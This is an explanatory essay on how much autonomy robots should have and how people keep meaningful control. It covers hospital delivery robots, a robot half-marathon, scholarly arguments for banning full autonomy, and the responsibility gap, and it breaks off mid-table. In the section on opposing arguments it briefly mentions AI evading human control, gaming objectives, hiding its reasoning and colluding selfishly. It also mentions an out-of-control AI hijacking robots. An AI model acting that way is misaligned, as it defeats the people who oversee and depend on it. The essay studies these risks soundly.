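# Autonomous robots and human control: what evidence should come before more autonomy, and how trials shape public trust

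## What do autonomy and human control mean for a robot?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves itself, or other things, in response. ISO 8373, the international vocabulary standard for robotics, includes "a degree of autonomy" in its definition of a robot, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the field, *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*. Every robot therefore has some autonomy, and the useful questions are how much and over what. Autonomy here means how much of a task a robot perceives, decides and carries out without a person's input, under stated conditions. Human control means people's ability to set, limit, correct or stop what the robot does, before or during operation. Whether more autonomy means an equal loss of human control depends on details that are easiest to see in a single machine.

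Hospital delivery robots are a useful example because their job is simple and the idea is old. HelpMate was already carrying supplies, meals and samples in the 1980s, steering mainly by stored maps, according to the review *Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care*. Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, makes a current example, Moxi, a 300-pound wheeled robot with one arm and a set of drawers. *'I'm mesmerized'*, a report from a Delaware hospital by the radio station WHYY, describes how a nurse enters an order on a touchpad on the robot's chest, the robot travels to the pharmacy or laboratory, and a staff badge opens the drawer.

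### One blocked corridor, four arrangements

Suppose such a robot is bringing antibiotics from the pharmacy to a ward and meets a bed parked across the corridor.

Under teleoperation, a remote operator watches the camera picture and steers the robot for the whole trip, including around the bed. The robot supplies the wheels and camera, while the operator makes nearly all the decisions, limited by what the camera shows and how quickly the picture arrives.

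Under remote assistance, the robot drives itself to the bed. If it meets a problem it cannot resolve, it stops and sends a question to a person at a distance, who suggests waiting or taking the other corridor. The robot then plans and makes the movement itself. If the connection drops, a teleoperated robot loses its driver, but a remotely assisted one can carry on until it next needs help. Remote assistance fails, however, when the robot doesn't detect a problem. If its sensors miss a glass door, it sends no question, and nobody learns of the error until something breaks. An error that the robot neither detects nor reports is called a silent failure.

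Supervision deals with this in principle, as long as the supervisor is paying attention. A person watches one or several robots at work and can step in without being asked. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who shaped much of the field's vocabulary, treated this "supervisory control" as a type of human-robot interaction separate from teleoperation. The supervisor in the hospital sees the bed and the robot slowing down, and steps in only if the robot does the wrong thing.

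In the last arrangement, nobody watches the robot. The hospital has fixed in advance where it may go and what it may carry, and within those limits it finds another route by itself. If there is no other route, it enters a safe fallback, the state or sequence of actions for when it cannot continue. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a fixed order for the fallback: secure any held object, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person, and wait. With the antibiotics, the robot would keep them in a locked drawer, stand by the wall and message a named member of staff, and a person would still finish the delivery.

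A robot can have different levels of autonomy in different parts of the same job. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital pharmacy where staff pack infusions into the robot's compartments and enter the destination on a screen. The robot then drives there by itself on preprogrammed routes. It is highly autonomous in driving but has no autonomy in choosing its cargo or destination.

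### Ten levels, six levels, and what they leave out

Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known general scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea machines. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then picks one, but the person can still do something else. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice and gives the person time to stop it. From level 7 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it judges a report necessary at level 9. At level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

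Levels 5 and 6 differ only slightly on paper, but the difference determines what a robot does when the person responsible has left the desk. In the corridor, a level 5 robot proposes a detour and waits for approval, so it stands still if nobody answers. A level 6 robot announces the detour and takes it unless somebody objects in time, so it drives off even if nobody is there to object.

The engineering body SAE International classifies driving automation in cars into six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency help. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road throughout. At level 3 the system does the driving and the person must take over on request. At level 4 the system also brings the car to a safe state by itself, so nobody has to stand ready.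 However, it drives only inside its operating domain (in driving, the "operational design domain"), which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which its makers designed it and for which it has permission. Level 5 removes that restriction.

Both scales run along a single line from person to machine, which leaves out the task and the place. The pharmacy robot would score near the top for driving and near the bottom for choosing what to deliver, and an average of the two would describe neither. A shuttle on one fenced loop and a taxi covering a whole city can both be level 4. The SAE standard calls for stating the domain alongside the level, but people tend to quote the level alone. Eide and Holt attach permission to one identified robot, one class of task and one site, so the same machine could hold a high level in a warehouse and a low one in a care home. I can't see how a single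 number per robot could capture that difference.

Robots at the same level of autonomy can also differ in who is able to stop them. In *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, a nurse at Tacoma General Hospital in Washington State told Proof News that Moxi had followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride up to the robot's floor, let it get off, and go back down. The person closest to Moxi seems to have had no practical way of moving it, while another robot at the same level might have a stop button that any passer-by can press. Some researchers plot autonomy and control on two separate axes for this reason.

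### Three times at which people exercise control

People exercise some control over a robot before it starts work. When engineers design it, they cap its speed and the force of its arm, require a badge to open its drawers, and choose what it does when something fails. These safeguards work even when nobody is supervising the robot, but they protect only against problems the engineers foresaw, and only as well as the engineers built them.

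At deployment, the organisation that uses the robot decides where and when it may run and what it may carry. Nurses at Good Samaritan, a hospital in the same group as Tacoma General, told Proof News that they did not send blood samples with Moxi because it got lost between floors and a late sample would be useless. Their decision removed the most harmful kind of failure without any reprogramming. An organisation can also stop using the robot entirely, which takes no technical skill, as Good Samaritan did in July 2024 and Tacoma General did in August 2025.

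During operation, people control a robot by watching it, answering questions, stopping it and rescuing it. The term "human in the loop" usually refers only to this kind of control. No other kind can respond to something nobody expected, but it depends on a person who is available, understands what is happening and has time to act. People may therefore have tight control over a robot through its design and permitted area even when nobody is operating it, and very little control over one that someone watches full-time.

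### Robots in the field in late 2026

Robotaxis such as Waymo's carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo says the car drives itself throughout and requests help from remote staff when it can't interpret a scene. By that description, this is remote assistance, regardless of how many cars each staff member can serve.

Hospital robots have a mixed record. Diligent Robotics told Proof News that nearly 100 Moxi robots were in more than 25 hospital systems and had completed over 1.3 million tasks. S&P Global (2026) reports more than 25 hospital facilities, which would be a smaller deployment, since one system can own many hospitals. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five confirmed that they still did, and the others did not reply, so it is unclear how many have stopped. An intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan said the robot had trouble with lifts and eventually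 needed a handler to walk with it, but Diligent Robotics announced in 2024 that Moxi had made more than 110,000 lift rides without human intervention.

Both accounts can be true. A total of successful rides doesn't show how many rides the robot attempted or how many ended with somebody coming to help. Settling the question would require the intervention rate, which is how often a person has to correct or rescue the robot per hour, mile or task. The review *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports very high success rates for unassisted navigation in hospitals, so the nurses' experience may reflect an early machine in difficult buildings. Diligent's chief executive told Proof News that those early deployments helped the company refine how the robot uses lifts.

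Even robots that navigated perfectly would still need people's help. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) describes a simulation based on 33,079 real transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. In the simulation, the porters whom the robots were meant to relieve also had to load, receive, clean and recover them. With two robots, this work took 56.4 minutes per 100 beds per day. The porters' free time in stretches of ten minutes or more fell by 11.5 minutes per 100 beds per day, and slightly more deliveries were late. The staffing and deadlines were assumed, so these figures would not apply to another hospital, but supporting the robots would probably take up porters' time there too.

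On the pavement, human help can be hard to see. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours in two districts of Seoul walking alongside delivery robots and interviewing the people around them. Workers in casual clothes followed the robots with phones and controllers, adjusted their routes and speeds, and hid in nearby buildings during handovers, coming out only when a customer struggled. In the morning, they drove the robots manually to their waiting places. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". The robots were closely supervised and sometimes teleoperated, although a passer-by would have thought they were working alone.

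Warehouse robots often need less moment-to-moment help, largely because the owner controls the floor and can keep people out of the way. Humanoids are now entering warehouses too. Eide and Holt relay Agility Robotics' claim that its two-legged robot Digit works commercially in logistics sites. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) mentions an 11-month pilot at a BMW plant in which a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 components. A total of parts moved has the same gap as a total of lift rides.

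Homes are the newest setting. The company 1X says it is shipping a humanoid robot called NEO. When it opened orders in October 2025, it offered to have its staff control the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. A buyer would want to know what share of the housework would be done by remote control.

### Why a demonstration is different from deployment

On April 19, 2026, a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. A year earlier the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, and operators guided most of the robots all the way, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). This time about 40 percent of the field navigated without remote control. To encourage this, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots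 by 1.2, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026). Another Honor robot, with an operator following it in a golf cart, crossed the line first in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but lost because the penalty raised its time to just under 58 minutes.

The winner navigated by itself, which is a real achievement for a two-legged machine at that speed, but the conditions were favorable. Barez points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. More than 70 teams had rehearsed the full race procedure at night a week before, Global Times reported in *Humanoid robot half-marathon approaches; China's robotics sector grows* (2026). In the final sprint, the winner hit a barricade and fell, and it finished only after staff made adjustments, according to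 ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026).

The race's operating domain was one strip of road on one morning. The robot handled the navigation and people handled the recovery. That division was fair for a race, which tests how fast a robot can run. A hospital or delivery firm needs to know how the robot would perform on an unrehearsed route, with people in the lane, and on its two-hundredth day, and who would pick it up if it fell. One rescue in 50 minutes does a racing team little harm. At that rate, a robot working the 22-hour day that WHYY reports for Moxi would need help about 26 times a day. A single fall is far too little to estimate a rate from, and sprinting is harder on a machine than rolling down a corridor, but the calculation shows why a finishing time cannot replace a log of interventions.

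Watching a robot closely is no substitute for the log either. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of how people react when a medical robot fails, a trained operator ran the robot from out of sight while participants believed it was acting autonomously. This standard research method works because a remotely operated robot and an autonomous one look alike from the outside. Long trials in working hospitals would give better evidence, but *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* finds that few assistive systems intended for hospitals have had long field tests. One of the exceptions it lists, a robot delivering medication, ran for 125 days in two patient care units.

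## Why do some people oppose robots with little human control?

People who want to keep tight control over robots build much of their case on the shortage of long field tests. No single author makes the whole case, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. Homes, hospitals and streets keep producing situations in which nobody has tested the robot.
2. A robot's errors can injure people, and nobody can undo an injury.
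3. Robots of the same model run the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them.
4. A machine cannot answer for the harm it causes.
5. People should therefore keep the power to direct a robot and to stop it, until evidence shows that it can work safely without them.

Tests and field records can support or weaken the claims about untested situations, injuries and shared faults. They provide no evidence about whether a machine can be held responsible for harm, which is a moral and legal question.

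### Untested situations and shared faults

Engineers used to keep an industrial robot safe by mapping the path of its arm and putting a cage or a laser tripwire around it. As Barez explains, the newer robots for homes and hospitals run on foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that also power chatbots. When someone asks such a robot to clean up a spill, it interprets the kitchen and plans on the spot, so there is no fixed path to fence off. In his example of pouring from a kettle, the tilt and the flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a test of the pouring movement would miss the danger to the child.

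In *Embodied AI*, a review of the risks of AI systems with physical bodies, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write that models trained in simulation often behave differently in the real world. Their hypothetical example is a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. They also cite reports that injuries rose at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived. These reports are more direct evidence, but they don't show that the robots caused the rise, since the pace of work may have changed at the same time.

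A fault or cyberattack can also spread from cloud data or decision software to the physical machine, according to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the same field. In a hospital, an outdated map on a server could send a delivery robot towards a staircase even though its wheels, brakes and cameras all worked. The amount of harm depends on the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs into an object it wasn't tested with usually just gets stuck, but a 300-pound robot in a ward of frail patients could break someone's hip.

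Shared software makes an error more frequent across a fleet. In a hypothetical example, an update makes robotaxis misjudge a situation that occurs once every 10,000 miles. A human driver with the same blind spot would meet that situation roughly once a year, but a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would meet it about 20 times on the first day. Shared software also speeds up repair, because one correction can reach every car overnight, which isn't possible with a million human drivers. Whether faster repair outweighs the more frequent errors depends on how soon somebody notices the fault, and a failure with no obvious signs can go unnoticed for a long time.

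### Who defends which version

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to making machine autonomy a design goal. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he blames an "autonomy-first" approach for fatal accidents with self-driving cars, failures of missile systems in the second Iraq War and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He also mentions a Tesla that could not distinguish a white truck from the sky and drove into the truck. He wants more automation that people can anticipate and direct, including better collision avoidance. Some of his examples are awkward for his argument, because a person's presence did not prevent the crashes. The Boeings had pilots at the controls, and Tesla's system required the driver to keep watching the road.

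In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They write mainly about software agents, programs that make their own plans for reaching a goal, and rank them by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second-highest, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. At the highest, the only level they call "fully autonomous", the system writes and runs new code. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

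Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that risks to people rise as users cede control. They collected statements about agents from surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them by the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how more autonomy would affect each value. They did not measure how often agents cause harm. They found that autonomy brings both risks and benefits for some values, such as efficiency, but concluded that it increases the risk to safety. Automatic emergency braking is a counterexample among machines with bodies, because it briefly takes control from the driver to make a crash less likely.

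The ban would affect few of today's robots. A delivery robot that follows routes and uses functions from its engineers does not write its own code, even if nobody watches it. A robot can also have physical limits that no program can change, such as a motor too weak to crush a hand. But people cannot correct a collision before it does damage, as they often can with a bad document. The worry about ceding control therefore applies to robots too, but the level of autonomy at which it becomes serious depends on force, speed and who is nearby, which a ranking of software does not cover.

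Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, set a different limit on autonomy. They describe three levels: at the first, a system achieves the objectives it is given; at the second, it adapts to changes around it; and at the third, it develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without "responsible human oversight". They reject any end date for the rule against full autonomy, because some of their reasons for it would always apply.

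Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments against AI with little human control, beginning with a threat to human existence. Seven more concern machines with bad or misaligned values: inherited human faults, bias, evasion of human control, selfish coordination between agents, scoring well by unintended means, hidden reasoning and ethical dilemmas. The other four are security, job losses, blind trust and a growing number of AI risks. The arguments about security and blind trust apply to robots unchanged, but those about machines that replace their goals apply poorly to a hospital robot that goes where a nurse sends it. The argument about growing risks relies on an OECD count of incidents reported in the media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after February 2023. The count covers AI in general, and wider use and more press attention would push it up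 even if each system became safer.

Adewumi and colleagues also answer six objections: that removing people would speed up progress, that developers can make AI friendly, that safety protocols are enough, that agents will cooperate, that a truly autonomous agent would be ethical, and that full autonomy is impossible. Their usual answer is that human oversight is still necessary. For example, they welcome safety protocols but note that these don't guarantee safety. Human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either, so their own proposal would fail by that standard. They also leave out the objection that matters most for robots, that the human operator may be more dangerous than the robot.

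In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry about combining mobile, dexterous robots with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker, or an AI system out of control, might exploit a weakness common to many robots and turn them against people. Even a well-tested robot could be vulnerable, because safe operation in the past is little evidence of what it would do if somebody hijacked it.

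Even so, they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They consider broad bans undesirable and hard to enforce, but would ban particular combinations, such as weapons on generally capable civilian robots. Otherwise, they think a robot should have only the features its job requires, and its makers should justify each addition, because a hacked humanoid can do far more harm than a hacked vacuum cleaner. Remote human control also creates a risk, since an attacker could exploit the wireless link that lets a person stop a robot. They therefore want the link encrypted and open only to authorised controllers.

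### If nobody controlled it, who answers for it?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that people can fairly hold someone responsible only if that person had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. If you use a candle properly and burn down your house, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions are not part of what people understand about using a candle.

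A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory makes it hard to decide who is responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns by trial and error that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The parents who switched it on did not choose the galloping, and the manufacturer could not predict what the dog would learn. If neither had enough control, nobody can fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he did not recommend it.

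*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues against using autonomous robots, but only in war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong target, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for the commander to control but too immature to blame. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death. He accepts that requiring human approval for every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects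 the speed of combat to push people out of those decisions.

Sparrow's conclusion depends on that rule of war, and civilian life has no rule as strict. When an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as Matthias observes. The law can also make a company pay for harm it did not foresee, as many countries do with defective products, and a company that sells a learning robot has chosen to sell something it cannot fully predict. Some philosophers suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does.

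This is a good reply about compensation but a weaker one about blame. An injured child's family may receive money without learning that anybody did wrong, perhaps because nobody did. The reply also relies on product liability and consumer law, which Barez notes are untested in these new situations. Those who might be liable when a robot injures someone include the user who gave the command, the company that built the body and the company that trained the model. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, also finds liability unclear when a failure arises from a chain of people, robots and surroundings. Legislators could settle much of this by specifying in advance who must pay.

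Putting a person at the controls does not close the responsibility gap either. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible, even though the technician gave every command. A remote operator with a poor picture and a slow connection is in a similar position, and may be blamed for something he or she could not have prevented. The fact that machines cannot answer for harm is a strong reason to require a named person or company that can, but a weaker reason to require somebody to steer.

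### The harm that human control leaves in place

Human drivers also kill many people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, who said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. If automated cars would have killed fewer people, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify the people who would have lived.

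Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer automated cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes their model, which compares road deaths over time under different rules for when companies may sell these cars. A permissive rule allows sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to passages from their main report quoted in Canadian Underwriter, the permissive rule saved more lives in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in every condition they explored in the long term. Over 30 years, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives, and in some cases more than half a million.

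If every car in America became 10 percent safer at once and never improved again, about 3,520 fewer people would die each year at the 2015 rate, or roughly 106,000 over 30 years. The largest estimates, at half a million lives saved, are nearly five times as high, so most of that benefit must come from later improvement. This depends on the assumption that cars already on the road improve sooner than cars whose release is delayed. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that larger gains later may require accepting small risks at the start. If most of the learning could happen in simulation or with safety drivers on board, waiting would lead to fewer avoidable deaths.

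It is also hard to know whether a car is 10 percent safer before selling it. According to an earlier RAND report, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves by 2015, too few to compare their rates of injury and death with those of human drivers. Companies have driven far more since, but IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, reports that developers other than Waymo release few or no mileage figures and that no national rule requires them to. In practice, a permissive rule would let in some cars that only appeared to be 10 percent safer.

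Public reaction could also reduce the benefit. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) argue that automated vehicles will win public trust only if they match or exceed the safety that people expect of ordinary ones. A car that was slightly safer on average would technically meet that condition. But if early crashes frightened buyers away, developers would have fewer cars on the road to learn from, and later safety gains would shrink. The people at risk in the early years may also not be the ones who benefit later, and pedestrians never agreed to take that risk. These objections weaken the case for selling cars as soon as they seem safer, but they don't justify waiting for perfect cars, since human drivers aren't perfect either.

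Outside driving, the harm from delay varies widely. Without a robot to carry antibiotics, a porter usually carries them, which causes almost no deaths. A robot that folds laundry at home wouldn't prevent deaths either. But for someone who cannot move about unaided, waiting could mean more years without help. Perlo and colleagues count such assistance among the main benefits of AI systems with bodies.

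Some dangers leave no time for a person to step in. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 66 feet before braking. Waiting for a remote assistant's approval to brake would add to that distance. People can still control the car, but they have to do it beforehand, by deciding when it must brake and testing that it does.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that robots could save lives in places that are dangerous for people, by defusing bombs, removing poisons or working in hazardous factories. A bomb-disposal robot can do much of this work while a person controls it remotely, so danger alone does not justify autonomy. The case for autonomy is stronger when the connection to the operator is slow or unreliable, as it is on Mars. Dangerous places also tend to have few bystanders, and a robot that makes a mistake there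 will often damage only itself.

### Absolute bans and conditional bans

Some researchers want absolute bans, which would apply whatever the test results. Adewumi and colleagues want to ban systems that set their own objectives without oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues want to ban agents that write and run their own code. Shneiderman wants no fully autonomous weapons, even where the case for autonomy in defence is strong. That position rests partly on the principle that a person should answer for a decision to kill, and no safety record could meet that requirement.

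An absolute ban is much harder to defend for robots that carry passengers or medicine. If a robot injured fewer people than human workers doing the same job in the same place, and a company was accountable for the remaining injuries, a ban would leave the job to workers who injure more people.

Under the conditional version, the people who want to remove human control would have to produce evidence first. They would need records from the kind of place where the robot will work, including the number of attempts as well as the failures, and independent checks for errors that the robot did not report. They would also need to compare how often and how badly the robot injures people with the injuries human workers cause in the same job. For a fleet, the company should show that it can catch a bad update while only a few robots have it, and stop the others. The people responsible for the stop control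 would have to demonstrate that they can use it in time under realistic delays. A named company would also have to accept liability and keep the records needed to reconstruct an accident. Shneiderman proposes putting the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot.

Before the results come in, someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety in Embodied AI* finds little agreement on what level is acceptable in public places or homes. If nobody sets a limit, opponents can keep asking for more evidence until the conditional ban becomes absolute. A company that sets its own limit after the trial can choose one its robot has already met.

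## Can a highly autonomous robot stay under meaningful human control?

A conditional ban makes sense only if a robot can gain autonomy while people keep control over it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels on a single line, so more autonomy always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the scale "mind-limiting" and replaces the line with a square that has separate axes for automation and human control.

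### Two axes instead of one

Shneiderman's square plots how much the computer does by itself against how much control people have. A clock, a mousetrap and a land mine have little of either. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves little automation and high human control, which people prefer because they enjoy doing these things themselves. An airbag or an implanted defibrillator is highly automated and leaves people almost no control, since it has to act before anyone could decide. Shneiderman accepts such machines if their makers test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use. For complex, poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both automation and human control.

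He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had too much automation. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing neither described the software in the manual nor trained pilots to switch it off. Too much human control can also kill people, so good design may take some powers away from them. For example, a pilot who engaged reverse thrust in mid-air could crash the plane, so a lock prevents it until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

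Shneiderman gives the phone camera, the lift and the surgical robot as examples that combine high human control with high automation. The camera sets focus and exposure, and the user can tap the screen to correct the focus. The lift moves, stops and opens its doors by itself, while passengers choose the floor and firefighters can override it. The surgical robot lets a surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach places.

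People clearly control the camera, the lift and the surgical robot, but probably not all of them are highly autonomous. The camera doesn't choose what to photograph. The lift never picks a floor, and its shaft keeps out nearly everything unexpected. In most operating theatres the surgical robot's instruments follow the surgeon's hands, which is close to teleoperation. In each case a person sets the goal and the machine takes over a subtask. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems* (2022) gives a similar example, a car that holds the temperature its driver has chosen. In The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI*, Shneiderman similarly describes combining high automation for some tasks with high human control for "creative and personal preference tasks". A machine can therefore be placed in the best corner of the square because people control one task and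 the computer performs another, but a single point doesn't show that division.

Shneiderman probably wouldn't mind the objection, because he doesn't regard autonomy as a goal. He writes that most consumers, doctors and pilots have no interest in it and want machines that improve their own performance. In a journal article later that year with the same main title, he asks designers to think of tool-like appliances and remotely operated devices instead of autonomous teammates. His position is consistent, but his three examples can't show that people would keep control of a robot that decides for itself how to reach a loosely stated goal.

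Shneiderman's design for a hospital pain pump is a better test because the patient and the machine both affect the dose. The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more. The software chooses an amount to suit that patient and prevents an overdose, while a control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, reviews their records and deals with failures. Simpler pumps typically block a second dose for 6 to 10 minutes and cap the total over 1 to 4 hours. The proposed pump combines high automation with high human control over a single decision, but he reports no trial of it.

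In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Shneiderman's later book, Andrada doubts that doing more with a machine always extends a person's abilities. People who rely on GPS may get worse at navigating. Likewise, a robot's supervisor could lose the skill needed to take over while still having the power to do so. Shneiderman's 2020 paper lists the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant among its open questions. It also calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, designers have to rely on their own judgment to place a robot on the square.

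### From autonomous weapons to care robots

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the term was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The principle was that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Many governments supported it but disagreed about what it required. Some scholars insisted that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happened. Others thought a commander who had followed proper targeting procedures had enough control even after launching the weapon. Liu and Xu find that the term still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of the law of war.

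In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the term a philosophical foundation and extended it to civilian machines, arguing that transport accidents and healthcare can affect lives as much as military operations do. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to control anything.

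The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by counting the machine as part of the way people decide, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. One example of failure is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It got the answers right, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

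The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they are answerable but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because nobody in either group has both kinds of understanding.

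Responsibility can be traced to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, whoever releases a learning robot that nobody understands is responsible for that choice, which partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap.

Neither condition requires anybody to watch the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say people can also meet the tracking condition by changing the machine's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane.

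### Four properties to design for

"Respond to the relevant moral reasons" is hard to turn into a specification. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore translate the two conditions into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays inside it. The domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure somebody, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
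2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge. If the driver believes the car is in control and the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is driving.
3. The people responsible have the ability and the authority to act. Nobody should carry more responsibility than their authority covers, or have authority over something they aren't able to do.
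4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to human decisions. People who make those decisions know at the time that they are responsible, and investigators can later find the decisions behind any outcome.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the four properties through discussion across several disciplines, without running an experiment. They believe a system that completely lacks any one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four doesn't guarantee it. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Other researchers applied the properties in a driving simulator in 2026.

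### A resident asks for insulin

Suppose a care home resident with diabetes asks a robot for her insulin before breakfast. The robot can unlock a medicine cabinet and bring her a prefilled pen. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so her usual dose could leave her unconscious if she has already had it or doesn't eat. No sensor can measure the pain felt by the patient with the pain pump, but a glucose reading and the medication record may reveal a danger that this resident cannot feel or has forgotten.

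In the first design, her doctor and the nurse manager have set rules for the robot. It brings the pen without anyone's approval, but only to the person named on the prescription, near the scheduled time, when the glucose reading is above the doctor's limit and the record shows no recent dose. Otherwise it keeps the cabinet locked, explains why, and calls the nurse on duty, who sees the reading and the record and can overrule the robot's decision to deliver or withhold the pen.

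In the second design, the robot sends every request to an operator in a remote centre, who has ten seconds to approve or refuse it. The operator sees the camera picture but not the glucose reading or the medication record, and answers hundreds of requests in a shift. The contract makes the operator responsible for the outcome.

Testing both designs on four mornings would show which one tracks the relevant reasons. On the first, the dose is due and the reading is normal. On the second, a nurse gave and recorded the dose an hour ago. On the third, the reading is too low. On the fourth, the person asking is the resident's neighbour. The robot with rules brings the pen only on the first morning. The remote operator might notice the neighbour, but cannot tell the other three mornings apart and will probably approve them all. If 97 of every 100 requests are routine, the remote operator still gets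 at least 97 right, and a manager who checks only the total would see little wrong. The software that sorted wolves from huskies looked good for the same reason.

The second design also fails the tracing condition. Its engineers know what the operator can't see but expect the operator to catch mistakes. The operator expects to take the blame but assumes the robot has checked the record. In the first design, by contrast, the nurse manager has watched the robot fail in tests, knows it can't tell whether the resident will eat, and has signed the rules.

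| Property | Rules, with a nurse on call | Remote approval of every request |
|---|---|---|
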